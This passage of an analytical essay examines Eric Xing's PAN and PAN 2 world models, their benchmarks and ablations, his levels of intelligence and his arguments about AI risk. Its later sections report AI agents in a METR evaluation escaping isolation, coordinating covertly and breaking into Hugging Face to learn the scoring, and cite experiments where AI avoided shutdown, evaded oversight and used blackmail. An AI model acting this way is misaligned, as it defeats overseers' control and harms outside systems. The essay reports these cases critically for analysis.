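MiniMax, a commercial video generator, beat PAN on both kinds of action. Its average of 62.0 is about three points higher than PAN's, but the team used 250 test cases for open models and 100 for commercial ones, so the gap could be due to chance. Even a tie would be awkward for the claim that a video generator isn't a world model, because this test is the closest to Xing's own definition of a world model.

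PAN's clear lead is in staying coherent. Over nine steps its consistency fell from 87.0 to 69.9, while Cosmos 2 fell from 93.0 to 63.9 and Wan 2.1, the generator the team adapted into PAN's decoder, fell from 90.8 to 29.1. The improvement matters because an agent can't plan with a simulation that becomes incoherent after five steps. But neither long-horizon score directly measures whether the physics is right, so a bowl that kept its colour and moved smoothly through the oven door could do well on both.

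The comparison systems are also old. Apart from PAN, they date from 2025 or earlier, and they don't include Cosmos 3 or Genie 3.

### Four tasks out of fifteen

The planning tests matter most for Xing's case. In these tests, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that can interpret images, proposes actions and chooses among the results that PAN simulates. Xing and his co-authors report that adding PAN raised success by 26.7% on open-ended household tasks and 23.4% on arranging blocks on a table.

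These are percentage points. There were 15 household tasks and 47 tabletop tasks, and the figures are exactly 4/15 and 11/47. Converting the other results in the same way gives:

| World model | Single robot actions correct | Household tasks gained, of 15 | Tabletop tasks gained, of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 56.1% | +4 | +11 |
| Cosmos 2 | 31.1% | 0 | +2 |
| Cosmos 1 | 7.8% | +1 | −1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 15.5% | −1 | +5 |

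Four extra tasks are weak evidence. Even if PAN helped on four and hurt on none, chance would give a result that one-sided one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way. The tabletop result is much stronger evidence, because eleven tosses would all land the same way only about one time in a thousand. It is weaker if PAN also turned some successes into failures.

The bigger problem is that human assessors may have judged success from PAN's own simulated states. They decided whether each trajectory reached its goal, and Gao and colleagues don't describe carrying out the chosen plans on a robot or in a separate physics simulator. If they did judge PAN's simulations, a plan would count as successful even when PAN wrongly showed the blocks sliding into line. H-JEPA's planner exploited this kind of error in its own world model.

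*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* calls the missing measurement an exploitability gap. After a planner has optimised a plan against a world model, the gap is the difference between how well the plan does in the model and in reality. Almost none of the roughly forty decision-making papers in the survey reported it.

V-JEPA 2 scored 15.5% on single robot actions. The test offers one true next picture and three false ones, so random guessing would score 25% if the model simply had to choose. V-JEPA 2 doesn't normally take instructions in words, so the team attached a text encoder and fine-tuned it for this test. The low score may reflect that adaptation more than JEPA itself. It shouldn't count for much in the dispute with LeCun, especially as V-JEPA 2 came second on the tabletop tasks.

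### How much the language model contributes

The supplement to the PAN paper contains an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each one contributes. It compares Wan 2.1, the decoder after the first stage of training, and the full system with the Qwen backbone attached:

| Version | Action fidelity | Smoothness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 45.3 | 11.0 | 36.2 |
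| PAN without the backbone | 56.8 | 44.6 | 60.9 |
| Full PAN | 58.7 | 53.6 | 64.1 |

Between 79% and 89% of the improvement on each measure came before the team added the backbone, mostly from the sliding window and the new training data. The ablation can't separate the effects of those two changes because the first stage introduced both. Adding the backbone raised the smoothness score by nine points and the score for agent actions by 4.3 points, but the score for changes to the surroundings fell slightly, from 47.7 to 47.1.

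Those gains may not all come from the backbone, since the second stage also trained the decoder further. The ablation doesn't cover planning, so it is unknown whether the backbone contributed to the 4 and 11 extra tasks.

This is a weak result for the part of PAN that is supposed to do the reasoning. The essay proposed using an LLM because discrete words keep long plans stable, but PAN's backbone doesn't produce any words. PAN has one continuous level instead of the three levels in the sketch, and it has no learned tokens or switch. The team also didn't use RL to train any agent inside it.

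Xing and his co-authors report several other limits. Instructions in ordinary language can't express the continuous forces that a robot needs for delicate work. Objects also sometimes pass through surfaces or appear from nowhere. The team attributes this partly to Wan 2.1, because its developers optimised it to produce realistic-looking output, and suggests training a world model from scratch instead.

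### Whether agents can use a simulator

A good simulator doesn't guarantee a better agent. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models the option of simulating an action before taking it. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

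Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator available, one did the same and two improved slightly. GPT-4o's score fell from 40% to 36%, while GPT-5's rose from 47% to 48%. Requiring the models to simulate first made the results worse still. Some models kept replanning without making progress, and others misread what the simulation showed.

These results don't contradict PAN's. In WR-Arena, o3 has to compare several simulated futures at every step, whereas Qian and colleagues let the models decide when to simulate and how to use the results. They found that models often used the simulator to confirm a single guess, and they recommend testing several alternatives instead, which is close to WR-Arena's procedure. The agents they tested are also at least a year old, and newer ones may use simulation better. But since even perfect foresight didn't help most of these agents, the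 study shows that Xing's program needs more than an accurate world model.

Training an agent inside a simulator, as the essay recommends, avoids some of this trouble because the agent doesn't have to consult the simulator when it acts. The best support for this approach comes from a different lab's paper, *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions and then used them to simulate environments for RL. The resulting gains exceeded those from training in real environments alone. Because the simulator was itself a language model, the result supports Xing's case for RL in a simulator but not his case for going beyond language.

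### PAN 2

MBZUAI has since replaced much of the first design. It released PAN Arcadia, a research preview that generates visuals in real time as a user interacts with it, which Jason Hiner covered in The Deep View. PAN 2 followed on November 10, 2026. In the latest version of the first PAN paper, Xing and his co-authors still say they will release that model's weights and code. PAN 2's weights have been released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to gen-ai.news' *MBZUAI’s IFM Releases PAN 2, an Open 29B World Model* (2026).

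The new system is closer to the essay's sketch. In *PAN 2* (Xing, 2026), an LLM predicts the next *conceptual state*, a structured description of what happens and when, and a diffusion model then predicts what this looks like. The team trained the diffusion model from scratch, as it had proposed doing to fix the faults inherited from Wan 2.1. Le Fil IA's *L'IFM de MBZUAI publie PAN 2, un modèle de monde ouvert* (2026) gives its size as 29 billion parameters and reports that the default LLM is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

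In March 2026 Xing said PAN's backbone was built in-house. That doesn't match the first PAN, which uses Qwen's backbone, and it matches PAN 2 only if by "backbone" he meant the diffusion model.

PAN 2 completed 34.0% of multi-step plans, the highest of the six models compared, and 75.1% of individual steps. If each step succeeds 75.1% of the time and failures are independent, a four-step plan succeeds 32% of the time, close to the measured rate. Raising each step to 90% would raise the whole plan to 66%, which is why Xing expects plan completion to grow quickly as single steps improve. At the current step success rate, a ten-step plan would succeed about 6% of the time, and the mountaineer in Xing's essay needs hundreds of steps or more.

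Le Fil IA reports that PAN 2 still trails the video generator MiniMax-H3 on single actions, and that human judges preferred MiniMax-H3's output.

Removing the first PAN's backbone made little difference to the measures its team tested. In PAN 2's ablation, however, removing either the LLM or the diffusion model cut full-plan completion to 0%. The PAN 2 result is the best evidence so far for the essay's proposal to combine language with perception.

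It also complicates Xing's case against language models. The LLM in PAN 2 writes a description of what will happen, and the diffusion model renders it. The prediction that the glass will shatter may already be in the text before the diffusion model starts. If so, an off-the-shelf language model would be doing much of the world modeling, and it wouldn't have learned how through reconstruction. One way to find out would be to run the flip test on PAN 2 and check whether the written description already includes the box falling off the table.

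## What Xing says about AGI, timelines and risk

Xing thinks even a flawless PAN would not be AGI. On the *DataFramed* podcast in March 2026, he said that world models are an essential step but not enough, and that AGI might come after the last of four levels of intelligence. He had presented these levels in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, on a panel with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

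### From books to curiosity

The lowest level is book knowledge, in which Xing includes video as well as text because he regards both as intelligence "on a piece of paper". The next level is *physical intelligence*, which includes world models. MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos* (2026) quotes the hiking story he used to introduce it. A week earlier, he had been in the Austrian Alps with chatbots, travel guides and a Google map. He said that when the snow is too deep and the path has vanished, you have to rely on yourself.

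*Social intelligence* adds interaction with other agents. A system at this level would know its own limits and its partner's, and could divide a job "into two or 100" parts. Xing said nobody can ask a language model or a world model to help run a company or a country, because neither understands how people interact. *Philosophical intelligence* adds curiosity, so the AI looks for data and explains what it finds without being asked. He expects signs of identity and agency to appear at this level, and thinks it is probably the one that worries many people.

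He supported the social level by saying that "we haven't seen two LMs collaborating yet." Later evidence counts against this. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Xing could reply that he meant collaboration with mutual understanding, as between people. The agents could use a proof checker to confirm that each piece was correct, so they could combine their work without knowing much about each other, and a company has no such checker. But the agents did divide a very large job into parts.

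They also did it without any physical intelligence, which is a problem for the order of the levels. Xing gives no test for reaching a level and no argument that each level requires the one below it. The four levels look more like separate abilities than successive stages, and an AI could be good at one and poor at another.

### Why the agent stays outside the simulator

Curiosity and self-knowledge are properties of an agent, and Xing doesn't want the agent inside the world model. In the PAN paper, Xing and his co-authors write what happens at each step as a product of two probabilities:

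$$p(a, s' \mid s, g) = p_\pi(a \mid s, g)\; p_\mu(s' \mid s, a)$$

The factor $p_\pi$ is the agent's policy for pursuing its goal $g$, and $p_\mu$ is the universe's response. A world model approximates $p_\mu$ and learns from prediction errors, while an *agent model* supplies $p_\pi$ and learns from reward. Xing and his co-authors argue that if one model does both jobs, its predictions will drift towards rewarding outcomes, leaving the agent without a neutral simulator for comparing its options.

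An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a robot can carry a cup quickly, with a 30% chance of a spill, or slowly, with a 5% chance. A system that learns only from reward can estimate the chances at 90% and 60% and still choose correctly, because its estimate for walking slowly is lower. If its owner then tells it to carry hot coffee only when the risk is below 10%, the system refuses, even though walking slowly meets that limit. Training on prediction error would have corrected both estimates. The problem is worse if the reward comes from simulated spills instead of real ones, since the system can get more reward just by predicting fewer spills.

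Safety research offers some support for the separation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that models which both predict futures and choose actions can suffer *common-mode failure*, in which shared data or representations cause both parts to fail at once. A separate simulator is more likely to catch the agent's mistake, but it can still miss it because a planner can exploit the simulator's errors, as H-JEPA's did.

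*Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, June 2026) covers the agent's side and appears to be the paper that the PAN paper cites for the distinction. Xing, Deng and Hou call a system *agentic* if its competence comes from workflows that engineers built around it, and *agentive* if its abilities arise from within. Their proposed design, Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC), would break its own goals into smaller ones, keep an evolving sense of identity, and plan with a separately trained world model. The *configurator* is a learned component that regulates the agent's reasoning, including when it plans.

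The configurator addresses a weakness identified by Qian and colleagues. They found that most agents did no better with a perfect simulator, mainly because the agents had trouble deciding when to simulate, interpreting the results and using them. A month before the GIC paper, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), with Xing as last author, tested a configurator in a language model called SR²AM in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*. At each turn the model chooses whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or simply act. A plan lists proposed actions and the states that should follow them.

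The 30-billion-parameter version performed about as well as systems with 685 billion to a trillion parameters on mathematics, science, data tables and web searches. It used 26% to 95% fewer reasoning tokens than competing models of similar size. During reinforcement learning, its plans grew 22.8% longer, while the share of turns in which it planned rose by only two percentage points. For web browsing, though, the team limited the plans in its training data to at most two steps because the outcomes were so uncertain.

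SR²AM doesn't follow the advice in the PAN paper. One language model acts as configurator, planner, actor and world model, so the reward for the final answer also changes the weights that predict future states. In the supervised stage, a second LLM writes the example plans from complete recorded runs, so the predicted states can match what happened. The RL stage doesn't check predictions this way. Its reward depends only on a correct answer in the right format, so a plan full of false predictions can still receive the full reward.

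Xing's own team got good results from the kind of merged system he warns against. This doesn't refute his warning, because Deng and colleagues measured whether the model's answers were right and how efficiently it reached them, which could miss a bias in its predictions. A fair test would be to train a merged and a separated system on the same data, then change the goal and compare their predictions.

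### No date for AGI

Xing gives neither a date nor a probability for AGI in any of these interviews and papers. He came closest at Davos, where he told The Innovator that some people put AGI half a year away but that he has "a more grounded vision". By AGI he meant an intelligence "way better" than human intelligence, which many researchers would call superintelligence, so someone who expects AI to match people within a few years could still agree with him.

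On the panel he called world models "very primitive" and blamed architectures derived directly from language models. He also said "we are very far from there", but accounts differ on what "there" meant. *Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's own blog (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026), connects the remark to physical and social intelligence. In MBZUAI's longer quotation, the remark directly follows his description of philosophical intelligence, so philosophical intelligence is the better reading. If AGI comes after that level, it must be very far away too. But this conclusion combines remarks he made two months apart, and he was tentative about where AGI belongs.

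His November 2026 forecast about PAN 2's plan completion has no date either.

Xing's only near-term forecast that outsiders can check is about biology. He measures the progress of GenBio AI, his cell-simulation company, on a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels of self-driving cars. Virtual molecules are level 0, a virtual cell is level 1 and a virtual tissue is level 2. In January 2026 he expected the cell in "a year or two", or by early 2028, and the tissue a year after that. By March he expected a first version of the cell within months. It is unclear whether GenBio has delivered one.

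Xing told The Innovator that the Arc Institute (a research organisation) and others are wrong to call a model a virtual cell if it only predicts how a cell's RNA counts respond to a change. He said a real virtual cell should also predict the cell's shape, fate and other molecular responses, and help biologists choose which gene to knock out. A GenBio release that predicted only RNA counts would not meet his own standard.

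Even a proper virtual cell would not bring cures quickly. MBZUAI reports that Xing told The Washington Post in April that simulating a disease and testing drugs on it by computer was "still quite far". He says AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, cut one step of drug development from a year to a day, so a ten-year process still takes nine years and a day. As a guide to how long GenBio might need, he cited OpenAI, which he said started in 2018 and had a viable product by 2022 or 2023. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so his comparison actually suggests about seven years.

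### The checkpoint argument

In *The RenAIssance*, Xing (2023) attributed the portrayal of AI as an existential threat more to sensationalism than to science. At Davos he was more willing to discuss the danger, but he still thought existing safeguards could handle it.

According to the account of his remarks in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Xing argued that AI is software running on computers, and that it is fragile because removing one machine can crash a whole cluster. To do physical harm, AI has to get out of the computer, where it meets checkpoints built up over centuries of regulation. The idea behind a nuclear bomb is public, he said, but anybody who wants to build one still needs the materials and the laboratories. He also said that people adapt to new technologies and come out stronger.

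Xing defends open-source AI on similar grounds. He thinks the problem is the people who misuse a technology, and that keeping a model closed fails to stop them while preventing everyone else from studying and improving it.

Bengio supported openness for today's models but objected to releasing future ones that somebody could turn into weapons, comparing it to publishing the DNA sequence of a deadly virus. Xing answered that openness is how science works and that the existing checkpoints can manage the risk.

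The two analogies differ in how much work remains once the information is out. Someone with a bomb design still lacks the fuel, which is scarce and guarded by governments. Xing picked a case where the physical barrier is unusually strong, and his argument gets weaker as the missing ingredients get easier to obtain. Even if closing a model doesn't stop misuse, it could still reduce it. Nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

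Markovitz and colleagues report that Harari said people have no experience of building a society shared with AI and need a "correction mechanism" in case it goes wrong. He was thinking about consequences over 200 years. He also said that "extremely primitive" AIs had already destabilised the information system through social media, and that people do much of the hard work for AI by creating systems it can operate in, such as financial markets. If he is right, AI can do serious damage without acting in the physical world, and it can weaken the institutions that Xing expects to act as checkpoints.

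### The Hugging Face break-in

Six months later, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

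The break-in caused digital harm, so it doesn't contradict what Xing said about physical harm, but it does show how much his argument leaves out. The attack needed no materials or laboratories. The relevant checkpoint was the isolation of the agents, and it failed. The fragility of computer clusters is not much comfort either, since somebody has to notice a problem before switching anything off.

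The break-in is also a better counterexample to his remark about collaboration than the Fermat proof is, because nobody had put these agents on a team.

Xing associates people's fears with philosophical intelligence, a level he considers remote. Bengio told the same panel that experiments were already finding AI systems that tried to avoid shutdown, evaded oversight and were willing to use blackmail. The July agents looked for information nobody had asked them to find, which sounds a little like Xing's description of curiosity, but METR's account suggests that they sought it for the evaluation. Agents don't seem to need curiosity or an identity of their own to take serious unauthorised actions. This is an inference from METR's findings that Xing has not drawn.

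The agents belonged to a company that keeps its strongest models closed, and that didn't prevent the attack, which helps Xing's case. But Bengio was worried about strangers deliberately misusing a released model, and the break-in offers little evidence about that.

### What a better world model would change

Xing's reassurance about physical harm from AI rests on the difficulty software has in getting out of the computer. But he also told The Innovator that world models allow AI to "go into the real world to do things", so his reassurance weakens as his research succeeds. He doesn't make this connection himself, but it follows fairly directly from the two statements.

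An inaccurate world model is dangerous in a different way, because it can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching an obstacle that it can no longer see. If the world model's latent state omits the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may have no time left to stop. They add that a latent state can contain everything needed to predict reward and still lack the information that distinguishes a safe action from a dangerous one. Realistic video can hide such mistakes from a person checking the simulation, which is a particular concern for PAN because it produces video.

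They also point out that an agent trained on imagined experience, as Xing recommends, can keep the simulator's biases after it stops using the simulator. Correcting the world model later would not automatically correct an agent that had already learned from it.

A good world model could also make agents safer, and Xing's approach is close to Bengio's in this respect. Bengio wants to train an honest predictor whose predictions aren't influenced by whom they help, and to use it as a guard. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the guard would block the action if that chance exceeded a threshold chosen by society. The neutral simulator in the PAN paper could in principle serve as the predictor, though Xing and his co-authors present it as a planning tool. PAN 2 is currently far too inaccurate for this use. It gets about a quarter of single steps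 wrong, so it could hardly distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk.

*Critique of Agent Model*, which Xing co-wrote, says that agentive systems can have more autonomy and still remain under human oversight. But that oversight would be hard, because a fuller kind of agent would update its own parameters from experience after deployment, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes (2026). On the Davos panel, when Choi proposed AI that keeps learning in use, Bengio warned that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid once such a system had changed enough. Testing an agentive system before its release would not be sufficient, because its weights would keep changing afterward.
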